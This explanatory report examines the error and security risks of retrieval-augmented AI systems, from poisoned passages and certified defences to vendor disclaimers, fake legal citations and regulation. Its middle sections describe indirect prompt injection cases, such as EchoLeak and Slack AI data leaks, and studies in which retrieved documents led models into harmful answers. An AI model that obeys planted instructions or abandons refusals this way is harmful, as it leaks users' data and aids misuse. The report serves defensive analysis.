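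*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) measured how often a single false passage misled four systems, all running on GPT-5-mini. The test used 921 questions for which search normally found the right evidence among 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, and planted one false passage for each question. The planted passage was either an ordinary one that stated the wrong answer or one engineered to be found and believed. The table shows how often each system gave the false answer when it retrieved the false passage, counting only questions it had previously answered correctly.

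| Design of the system | Ordinary false passage | Engineered false passage |
|---|---|---|
| One search, then an answer | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| An agent that can search again | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Ten agents that read one passage each and debate | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| A model that writes code to work through whole articles | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Without false passages, all the designs except the debate answered about 92% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown little difference between them. The debating agents answered only 56.6% correctly, mainly because they often gave no definite answer. The last design probably did best partly because it used about 2,600 passages instead of ten, so the false one had less influence. Korn couldn't separate this from the effect of the method.

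The middle column also gives a rough idea of the effect of honest mistakes, since an outdated or careless document is much like an ordinary false passage. The last column is close to a worst case, because the attacker knew each question in advance.

### Letting each passage vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence with a proof of its robustness. In an ordinary system, a single hostile passage can affect how the model uses the others. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one planted passage controls only one of those answers.

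In a hypothetical multiple-choice question, eight of ten retrieved passages lead the model to answer A and two lead it to answer B. If an attacker changes two votes from A to B, A still wins by six to four, whatever the two altered passages contain. Changing three votes would produce a tie, and the proof would no longer hold.

Attackers can usually add passages more easily than they can alter existing ones. Two planted passages would push the two lowest-ranked passages out of the top ten. In the worst case, both of those had voted for A. The remaining eight votes then split six to two, and the planted passages bring B up to four. In general, with k passages of which k′ are planted, the winner is safe if

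winner's lead among the k − k′ remaining votes > k′

In the example, the lead is four and k′ is two.

Votes are harder to count when the model writes free text, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts keywords, at most once per answer, discards the rare ones, and has the model write the final answer from the rest. To certify a result, a program works out every set of keywords that could remain after an attack and checks that the model would answer correctly from each. Another version runs the model on each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Since a probability can't exceed 1, one passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

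The researchers tested RobustRAG with ten passages, one of them planted. On 100 short questions from RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly with the keyword version and 69% with ordinary RAG. The proof held for 38% of the questions, so no single planted passage, whatever its wording, could have made those answers wrong. The other 33% answered correctly had no such guarantee. In simulated attacks, the hostile passage succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 100% without the defence.

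How much accuracy RobustRAG loses depends on the version and the task. The version that adds up probabilities got only 62% of the same questions right. For biographies written by Mistral-7B, a quality score out of 100 fell from 78.4 to between 63.4 and 71.2. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

The proof assumes that only a few of the retrieved passages are planted. When five out of ten were planted, none of the answers could be certified. Xiang and colleagues explain that useful passages must outnumber planted ones. That is plausible for a web search on a popular subject, but much less so for the staff assistant, because perhaps only one document states how much leave employees get. The other passages would produce "I don't know", so a single forged policy would tie with the real one. Reading passages one at a time also makes it hard to answer questions that need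 two documents, such as the one about taking parental leave after a sabbatical.

Certification also requires clean passages and a known right answer, so it can rate a system on test questions but can't certify the answer an employee has just received. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes another certified defence, describes RobustRAG as proving that accurate responses are "always returned" when the number of malicious documents is limited. That is too strong, since the proof held for only 38 of the 100 questions above. Researchers are still looking for better ways to combine the answers, as in *PRA-RAG* (2026).

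### Instructions hidden in documents

Instead of a false statement, a planted document can contain text that the model treats as an instruction, which is known as indirect prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, explains the problem with the example of a candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's AI scoring system to approve them for interview.

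SQL injection is an older attack in which text that someone types into a web page runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it completely by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages together in one prompt, with no equivalent separation.

David C therefore concludes that "prompt injection attacks will remain a residual risk" and that there is a good chance they will never be fully preventable. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions. They can also mark retrieved text as data, which made attacks harder in Microsoft research he cites. But he warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because attackers can reword them endlessly.

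His main advice is to limit the damage with ordinary software rules that don't depend on the model. For example, a model processing an email from a stranger should have no more access to other tools than the company would give that stranger. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the task.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, rejects the argument that a defence which works 99% of the time is good enough because no security fix is perfect. The standard fix for SQL injection does work every time when programmers apply it correctly. A defence that stops 99% of attempts is also weaker than it sounds, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

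1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Attackers who learn from their failures might need fewer attempts, but repeated failures can also reveal them, which is why the NCSC post recommends logging what the system does. Partial defences are still worth having, though they shouldn't be the only protection for confidential files.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon, which suggests that some models have become harder to attack. The company has a commercial interest in showing that the threat remains.

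### Private material in the wrong hands

A retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question, regardless of who is asking. If a company puts payroll files and the handbook in the same collection, a question about pay can bring up someone else's salary, which may also break data protection rules. The reliable fix is to check the user's permissions before the search, so that forbidden passages never reach the model. Telling the model to keep salaries secret is much less reliable, because it may not follow the instruction.

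Hidden instructions can bypass these permissions. In August 2024, PromptArmor disclosed a flaw in Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat program Slack. An attacker could place instructions in a public channel and obtain data from private channels they had no right to read, according to 商傳媒's Chinese-language news report *提示注入攻擊威脅企業 AI 代理與 RAG 管道 設計缺陷成駭客目標* (2026).

In 2025, the company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions from an organisation's emails and files. An outsider without an account at the organisation could exploit the flaw, called EchoLeak, by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved the email while working for that employee, the instructions could make it gather other internal data and include it in a web request that the attacker could see. The employee didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak*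 (2025), a case study, calls this the first real-world "zero-click" attack on a language model product in use. Checking the employee's permissions wouldn't have prevented the leak, because employees are generally allowed to see the data that Copilot retrieves for them.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that Microsoft fixed the flaw in its online service and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper also describes a similar flaw in ChatGPT's deep research tool, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. That flaw leaked data from OpenAI's computers, so a customer who monitored only its own network could have missed the leak.

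These leaks required text from an outsider, access to private data and a way to send that data out. Removing any one of these stops the attack, however persuasive the hidden instructions are. For example, Amazon closed off one way to send data out of its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

But each fix blocks only one kind of attack. Microsoft had already fixed a related Copilot flaw in July 2024, but that attack required the user to click a link. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported in August that researchers had again made Copilot leak data, this time a password. A similar attack on Grok still worked when the article was written, although researchers had disclosed it in June.

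### Harmful answers from harmless documents

Retrieval can also make a system less safe even when nobody has tampered with the documents. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help writing malware. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study from the financial data company Bloomberg, tested whether models still refuse when they are given documents.

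The researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. Llama Guard 2, a judge model, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. Two judge models also checked the paragraphs and found harmful answers to the question in only 5.3% of the sets of five. The table shows the share of the models' answers that were unsafe.

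| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
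| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents made unsafe answers much more likely, but were so rare that they caused only a minority of the unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, 82% of the unsafe answers came from harmless documents. Gemma-7B was bad at using documents, and declined 22% of ordinary questions whose answers were in the text. This is why harmless documents appear not to affect it.

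Some models used harmless information for harmful purposes. One drew on a document about police tracking cars by GPS to give advice on using GPS to escape a pursuit. Others added dangerous details from their training, although they had been told to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to summarising sources.

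Not everything counted in these figures is seriously dangerous. The categories of harm included unlicensed legal advice and tailored financial advice, which a law firm or a bank might want from its own system. All eleven models are also old now.

Later studies found that the effect of harmless documents varies between models. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five newer but small open models on 346 harmful questions, with documents chosen to separate the possible causes. When a document contained the answer, the models gave the correct harmful answer to 41% to 91% of the questions, compared with 6% to 26% without documents. These answers came from Wikipedia, so users could have looked them up, but a company's private files might contain more dangerous material.

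Documents that were on topic but lacked the answer clearly increased unsafe responses only in Qwen-2.5-7B. All five models were safest with unrelated documents, so longer prompts alone don't explain the problem. But some of that safety came from models replying that the documents contained no relevant information. A model that declines for this reason may well answer when given a document that contains the answer.

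*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that even a page warning against a harmful act can make a model more willing to help with it. A Qwen model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote one after reading a page about emergency evacuation. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. Across eight open models, the average score rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.25 with a page that opposed the act, and to 2.91 with one that encouraged it.

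The two studies got similar results for the three models that both tested, although they seem to disagree about harmless pages. With opposing pages, the score for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while the scores for Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed. The score rose by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company therefore has to test the model it plans to use.

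Separate safety filters reduce the problem but also make mistakes. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding retrieved text changed the filters' verdicts on 10.9% of user requests and 8.4% of answers, mostly from right to wrong. When Nawal and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to screen web pages before the model read them, it flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly encouraged the harmful act. When they used it on the finished answers, it caught many harmful ones but wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of the acceptable ones.

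Testing the model without documents can also overstate the risk. An and colleagues developed prompts that got Llama-3-8B to answer harmful questions it had refused, but most of these prompts stopped working once they added documents. A safety test therefore has to include the retriever and the kind of documents the finished system will use.

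## What do vendors tell users about the remaining errors, and do users act on it?

The Decoder reported in 2026 that Google puts the notice "AI responses may include mistakes" under every AI answer in its search results. The notice doesn't include an error rate. It is also the same for every question, so readers can't use it to decide which answers to check. Checking once may not be enough, because two identical searches a few seconds apart can produce different answers.

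Vendors give more detail in their technical documentation and contracts, which most users probably never open.

### Three accounts of Microsoft Copilot

The consumer version of Microsoft Copilot searches the web for some questions and lists links below its answers. In a transparency note dated 18 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) introduces it as a way to "move from idea to finished work" and includes research among its intended uses.

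Further down in the same note, Microsoft is more cautious, warning that even when Copilot draws on highly regarded websites, its answers "might misrepresent that content" or be out of date. Microsoft adds that Copilot works best in English and that hidden instructions can deceive AI agents. This is more useful than Google's notice because readers learn that a link to a good source doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, and that answers in other languages may need more checking.

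However, the note's section on performance gives no error rate. Microsoft argues that two people can disagree about how useful an answer is, and broadly defines good performance as a product that "performs as users expect". That definition makes more sense for a poem than for a factual question, because an employee who expects 12 weeks of leave and reads "12 weeks" gets what they expected even if the right answer is 16.

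To measure errors, Microsoft collected conversations designed to bring out particular risks, including answers that the sources don't support, and had trained people or software score them. It updates these tests whenever the product changes. If Microsoft published an error rate from these tests, it would need to describe the conversations as well.

In terms of use that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) states that Copilot is "for entertainment purposes only" and tells users not to rely on it for important advice. Microsoft gives no warranty, which is a promise about quality that a customer can enforce. The terms include an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, which the user gives to Microsoft. For example, if a user publishes a false statement by Copilot that a local builder has gone bankrupt, and the builder sues Microsoft, Microsoft could ask the user to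 pay its legal costs. Users are also solely responsible for anything Copilot does on their behalf, such as sending an email.

| | Google's notice | Microsoft's transparency note | Copilot's terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | None | None in the section on performance | None |
| Questions tested | None | Conversations designed to bring out known risks | None |
| Weak spots | None | Misread or outdated sources, languages other than English, hidden instructions | Unreliable sources, convincing but incomplete answers |
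| Who bears the loss | Not mentioned | Not specified in the warnings, which ask users to review answers before acting | The user |

A customer who took the introduction seriously would use Copilot for work that the contract warns against. If an error cost them money, their own insurance might cover the loss, unless the policy excluded errors made by AI.

After people on social media mocked the "entertainment" wording, Microsoft called it "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing and promised to change it (ITPro, *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes*). The promise covered the product description, which matters less to a user who has suffered a loss than the missing warranty and the indemnity. Copilot users also accept Microsoft's general services agreement, which changed on 30 September 2026. Microsoft's (2026)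 summary of the main changes mentions a renamed Copilot section, but the only change it lists under warranties concerns Brazilian consumer law.

The Copilot terms don't normally apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations. An employee may therefore use similarly named products at home and at work under different contracts.

### "Fiduciary-grade" research

Companies that sell to professionals make bigger promises, as the legal vendors did with "hallucination-free". In summer 2026, Thomson Reuters opened early access to a rebuilt version of CoCounsel, which it describes as "fiduciary-grade". A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in another person's interest, as a lawyer does for a client. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, the company uses the term to mean that every answer draws on verified content, every citation links to a source the lawyer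 can open, and the lawyer can inspect the reasoning.

These are mostly properties built into the software, and the definition doesn't include an error rate. Steptoe points out that the lawyer still has to open and read each source.

A law firm could measure CoCounsel's error rate itself, but the result might not stay valid for long because Thomson Reuters decides when to change the underlying model. CoCounsel originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and now runs on Anthropic's Claude.

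### Links make answers more believable

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how links and other features affect trust. They showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. Each answer's text was the same for everyone, but some groups saw an added feature. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

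| Feature added to the AI answer | Change in trust score |
|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.09 |
| Google's explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Colours showing how certain the AI is | −0.16 |

The researchers also prepared second versions of seven answers, each with one link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the links group saw three of these altered answers. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for the altered answers, which could be chance. Participants who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each question than those who didn't. They spent the most time on the first question, but even there a bad link made no detectable difference to their trust.

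The increase from adding links was small, at less than a tenth of a point. The test of bad links was also fairly mild because it changed only one link in answers that had several, so it doesn't show how people would react if all the links were useless.

Two of the nine answers from Google contained real errors. The answer about how governments fight inflation recommended higher spending and tax cuts, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The answer about vaccines recommended a booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the cited article gave a much wider age range. Li and Aral left both answers out of the comparison between good and bad links because neither had a fully valid version. They kept both in the main comparison, where links clearly raised trust on only three topics. Inflation was one of them, so the links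 made people trust a partly wrong answer more.

The study tested Google's own explanation that "high quality web results" significantly reduce problems such as hallucination. The explanation had no effect on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. These people have the least experience of its mistakes, so they may need a warning more than reassurance.

### Few people check

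*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers without searching. For some participants, software then searched Google for pages relevant to the finished answer and added one or five as citations. Other participants got random citations taken from answers to other people's questions.

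Answers with citations got higher trust ratings than answers without them, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking, so participants probably opened and read the cited pages even less often. But they had little at stake, since they received two dollars for a task that typically took 17 minutes. Someone with a real medical or legal problem might check more often.

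If people checked wrong answers no more often than right ones, this much checking would hardly reduce the risk. With an invented error rate of 10%, and assuming that every check exposes the error, the share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed would be

0.10 × (1 − 0.098) ≈ 9.0%

People may be better than that at choosing what to check. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but it's unclear from the experiment whether they checked because they were already suspicious or became suspicious because of the check.

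Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their detailed results support this less clearly. Participants trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. When participants checked the random citations, their average rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Random and relevant citations looked the same until someone moved the mouse over them, so the lower ratings for random citations should have come from the few answers that people checked, unless the groups happened to differ.

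Together, the two experiments are good evidence that links make answers more believable and that many people don't look closely enough to notice a bad link. Neither tested whether people would open a real page, read it and realise that it doesn't support the answer. This mismatch is the most common problem with the citations described in earlier sections, and it takes more effort to discover than a broken link.

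### Warnings that point to the doubtful part

Some products mark individual sentences instead of putting one notice under the whole answer. Li and Aral tested this by marking low-confidence text in orange and high-confidence text in green. Showing both colours lowered trust, and showing only orange lowered it by a further 0.34 points. Participants in this group also spent about five seconds less on each question, so the marking didn't encourage them to study the answers more closely.

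Lower trust is an improvement only if people mainly lose trust in wrong answers, and Li and Aral didn't measure that. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) studied people's decisions in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* and found that people who searched with AI relied on it too much when it was wrong. In a second experiment, colour-coded highlighting helped people detect errors and make more accurate decisions.

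Highlighting can be much more efficient than a general warning if the software marks the right text. In the example in the section on measurement, a judge model flagged 130 of 1,000 answers, including 67 of the 100 bad ones. A careful reader who checked only the flagged answers would find those 67, compared with about 13 if they checked 130 answers at random.

The other 33 bad answers would have no flag. If the product showed unflagged text in green, readers might check it even less than they do now. A vendor that adds these colours should publish how often green text is wrong, as well as how many errors are marked in orange.

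### The State Farm filings

A lawyer can also skip a check because she believes the software has already done it. This happened in a lawsuit against the insurer State Farm, according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*. Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga had sued State Farm and others after a fire and delayed repairs made her house uninhabitable. In August 2026, her lawyers told the court that State Farm's motions cited cases, quotes and rulings that did not exist.

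The lawyer who had prepared the motions confirmed that seven citations across eight filings were to nonexistent cases. She also found wrong case names and quotes that did not appear in the cases she had cited. In a court filing, she explained that she had used an AI tool called Irys. She had wrongly believed both that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it "performed an internal cite check". The lead lawyer on the case told the court that he hadn't known about the use of AI, but he accepted full responsibility. The firm apologised and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*.

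*Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, a blog post by Brinsa about the case, compares the lawyer's account with Irys's current documentation. The documentation describes a search of CourtListener, Free Law Project's collection of court records, and a separate function called Cite Check, which is designed to confirm that a case exists, that its citation is accurate and that it is still good law. Irys also advertises that customers don't need Westlaw. Someone who had read the documentation would have known that the check was a separate step. But as Brinsa acknowledges, it doesn't establish which version the lawyer used or what she saw on her screen.

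The case therefore isn't evidence of how often Irys makes errors, and the made-up citations may have come from a part of the product that doesn't search. But it shows that a general warning about AI mistakes does little to help someone who thinks the software has already caught them. A label beside each citation, such as "not checked", would have addressed her mistake directly.

Another lawyer was also confused about Westlaw. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawsuit against an architectural firm in which a junior lawyer used AI to write a brief and didn't check that it was valid. Her supervisor told the court he had believed their law firm had recently acquired an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw.

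### Who pays for the checking

Vendors can reply, with good reason, that professionals have to verify their work anyway. Lawyers had to read the cases they cited before AI existed, and a tool that links each claim to a passage can make that reading faster. Steptoe agrees that the lawyer who signs the filing remains responsible for it.

The argument is weaker when the vendor also sells the tool as a way to save time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a brief with 30 citations takes eight hours to research and write without AI, and a tool drafts it in half an hour. If the lawyer then spends ten minutes checking each cited case, the checking takes five hours, and the tool saves two and a half hours rather than seven and a half. A vendor that advertises the larger saving while telling customers to verify everything has left the checking time out of its estimate.

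Lawyers can do part of this work much more cheaply with LawDroid's CiteCheck AI, which automatically checks the case citations in a document. At launch, it cost $25 a month for up to 100 reports, or as little as 25 cents each. *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (LawNext, 2025) reported that the tool would have caught the fake cases in a test document. With such a cheap automatic check available, lack of time is a poor excuse for citing a case that doesn't exist. However, the tool didn't check citations to statutes, regulations or law review articles.

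Even a fairly low rate of fake citations makes this check worthwhile. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The researchers checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener and Westlaw, and GPT-5.1 had a hallucination rate of 6.57%. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a brief with 30 citations would be

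1 − (1 − 0.0657)^30 ≈ 87%

A legal research tool that takes its citations from a database should invent far fewer of them than GPT-5.1, which is now an old model. Its remaining errors will more often be citations to real cases that don't support the point, and these take longer to find than invented ones.

AI can help with those too, but only if it has the sources. Steptoe recommends having a model retrieve the full text of every cited source and check each quote and claim against it, then having a second model repeat the check. The column contrasts this with *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a lawyer wrote a brief with ChatGPT's help and ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to look for errors, but 21 of the 23 quotes from cases were still invented. Steptoe reports that models are good at catching errors when they have the source text, but gives no detection rate. The judge models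 described earlier missed many errors even when they had the source, so a lawyer would still have to read the passages that matter most.

If the lawyer doesn't check, someone else has to, as the homeowner's lawyers did in the State Farm case. Princeton CITP points out that people without a lawyer, and AI agents, often lack access to the court decisions they would need to check. It suggests that courts should consider giving the public free access to all decisions.

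Vendors could reduce the time users spend checking by publishing separate error rates for different kinds of mistakes. If a tool almost never invented a case but misstated one ruling in ten, for example, a lawyer could rely on software to catch invented cases and spend the time reading the rulings. The argument that professionals check the output anyway doesn't apply to consumer products. Someone who asks Copilot whether two medicines are safe together has no medical training, and may have asked because they had no expert to consult.

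## What do regulators and courts require to be said and done about the remaining risk?

Google and Microsoft can warn users about mistakes without publishing an error rate because few laws require one. The European Union's AI Act will require accuracy figures, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. US regulators mostly act when a company advertises a figure it can't support, and courts decide who pays after someone relies on a wrong answer.

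### The AI Act's accuracy duties

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, usually the company that develops and sells a system. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable" (European Commission, *Article 9*, online copy of the text as amended in July 2026). A tool with a low average error rate could therefore still fail this requirement if one hazard, such as advice based on overruled cases, remained too serious.

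The provider has to take measures in much the same order that ISO/IEC recommend, and the last step can include training the organisations that use the system. But the act covers more kinds of harm, including damage to fundamental rights such as the right to a fair trial.

Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance, so a provider can't relax its standard after seeing a bad result. The article doesn't set a maximum error rate or define what is acceptable. Providers also have some freedom in how they apply the threshold, because the act doesn't specify whether to compare it with the measured error rate or with the upper limit of the confidence interval. Suppose a provider allows unsupported claims in at most 5% of answers and finds them in 40 out of 1,000. The measured rate of 4% passes, but the upper limit at 95% confidence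 is about 5.2%, which would fail.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its lifecycle. Its instructions must state that level and the metrics used to measure it. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what else the instructions must contain, including foreseeable circumstances that could lower the accuracy or put people at risk and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people.

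An invented declaration for a tool that finds precedents for judges might read: "On 1,000 questions about civil cases, 94% of answers contained only claims that the cited decisions supported. The figure fell to 81% when a higher court had overruled a cited decision." A court would learn far more from this than from Google's notice. But the figures measure only whether the cited decisions support the claims, so the tool could still miss the most important precedent. The Commission has to encourage the development of benchmarks, but the act doesn't prescribe a metric. Recital 74, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, urges providers to avoid misleading statements about performance, but recitals explain a law's purpose and don't create duties of their own.

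Article 15 also requires protection against outsiders who try to change a system's outputs. This duty seems broad enough to cover a forged leave policy in a RAG collection. The forgery doesn't fit the article's description of data poisoning as manipulation of the training data, because the model never trained on the forged policy.

### Which RAG tools count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways, whether or not it uses retrieval. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, the first applies if the AI is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product. The second applies if the system's use is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and justice.

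Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose determines whether it is on that list, so a provider can't take it off simply by requiring a person to review its answers. The Commission also assesses connected parts together, so a vendor can't present its retriever as a harmless search engine when the whole product helps to decide cases.

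| Tool | Classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| Suggests precedents to a judge by analysing the facts of a case | High-risk |
| Helps a party's lawyer prepare court filings | Not high-risk |
| Answers questions about deadlines on a court's website | Not high-risk |
| Lets court staff and the public search published decisions and read summaries | On the list, but exempt as a narrow procedural task |
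| Selects job applicants | High-risk |

Under this reading, companies that sell research tools to law firms won't have to declare how accurate the tools are, although those tools were wrong in 17% to 33% of answers in the 2024 test. The same software could count as high-risk if a vendor sold it to judges to analyse cases.

The boundary of the high-risk category is unclear for a RAG tool that answers a judge's legal questions. Under the draft guidelines, a tool that only retrieves decisions is harmless, but one that identifies and summarises the relevant legal points is probably high-risk. Yet the fourth row of the table, which comes from the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, also involves summaries. The main difference seems to be whether the tool analyses the facts of a particular case.

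The classification doesn't closely follow how much harm an error could do. A court's chatbot that gives the wrong deadline could make someone lose the right to appeal, but it isn't classified as high-risk, since it doesn't help a judge decide anything. The staff assistant probably wouldn't be high-risk either if it only answered questions about leave, but the recruiter's system that a candidate tried to trick with a hidden line in a CV would be.

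These classifications could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the act. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

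The duties are binding but don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. As of October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated. Providers therefore still have no official EU standard for measuring accuracy.

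Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. This duty applies well beyond high-risk uses, but a company can meet it without revealing how often the system is wrong.

### Accuracy claims in US advertising

The United States has no federal equivalent of Articles 9, 13 and 15 for AI in general. Its main consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies on a law against deceptive business practices. Under that law, companies need evidence for a factual claim before they advertise it, whether or not the product uses AI.

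The FTC's clearest case on AI accuracy concerned Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The company advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC put the figure at 53%, according to the law firm Benesch. That is little better than chance for a tool with two possible answers. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* explains that Workado marketed the tool for general use, although its training data was almost entirely academic writing. The FTC's final order of August 2025 bans Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. The company paid no penalty but had to notify its customers of the order.

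A RAG vendor could make the same mistake by testing its product on one type of question and advertising the result as if it applied to every type.

DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", a product closer to the legal research tools. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement that the FTC finalised in early 2025. The FTC didn't have to establish an error rate because its case was based on the lack of testing.

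The FTC has since narrowed its approach. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service (Krawiec, *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC brings fewer cases over what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them.

DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) covers the FTC's January 2026 resolution of a case against Growth Cave over its AI-related marketing. The FTC also settled with Air AI, which had allegedly deceived people about earnings and refunds, not error rates. CFO Dive reports an $18 million judgment in that case, of which the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. Neither case establishes how much testing a RAG vendor needs before it advertises a low hallucination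 rate.

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), published in July, warns companies that they may deceive consumers if they steer a system's output against consumers' reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law. It has limited relevance to RAG because it concerns deliberate steering, and most RAG errors are accidental. The public could comment on the proposal until 31 July, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

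### The Pieces Technologies settlement

State authorities can also act against accuracy claims. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals sent the company patient data in real time, and a generative model wrote the summaries from that data. Descriptions of the product don't mention a search step, so it may not have been a RAG system in the strict sense, but its model could also write something that the supplied records didn't support.

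JD Supra's *Fighting the Robots* recounts that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below one in 100,000, which is the same number. Even if it found no severe errors, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 independent examples to support that rate with 95% confidence.

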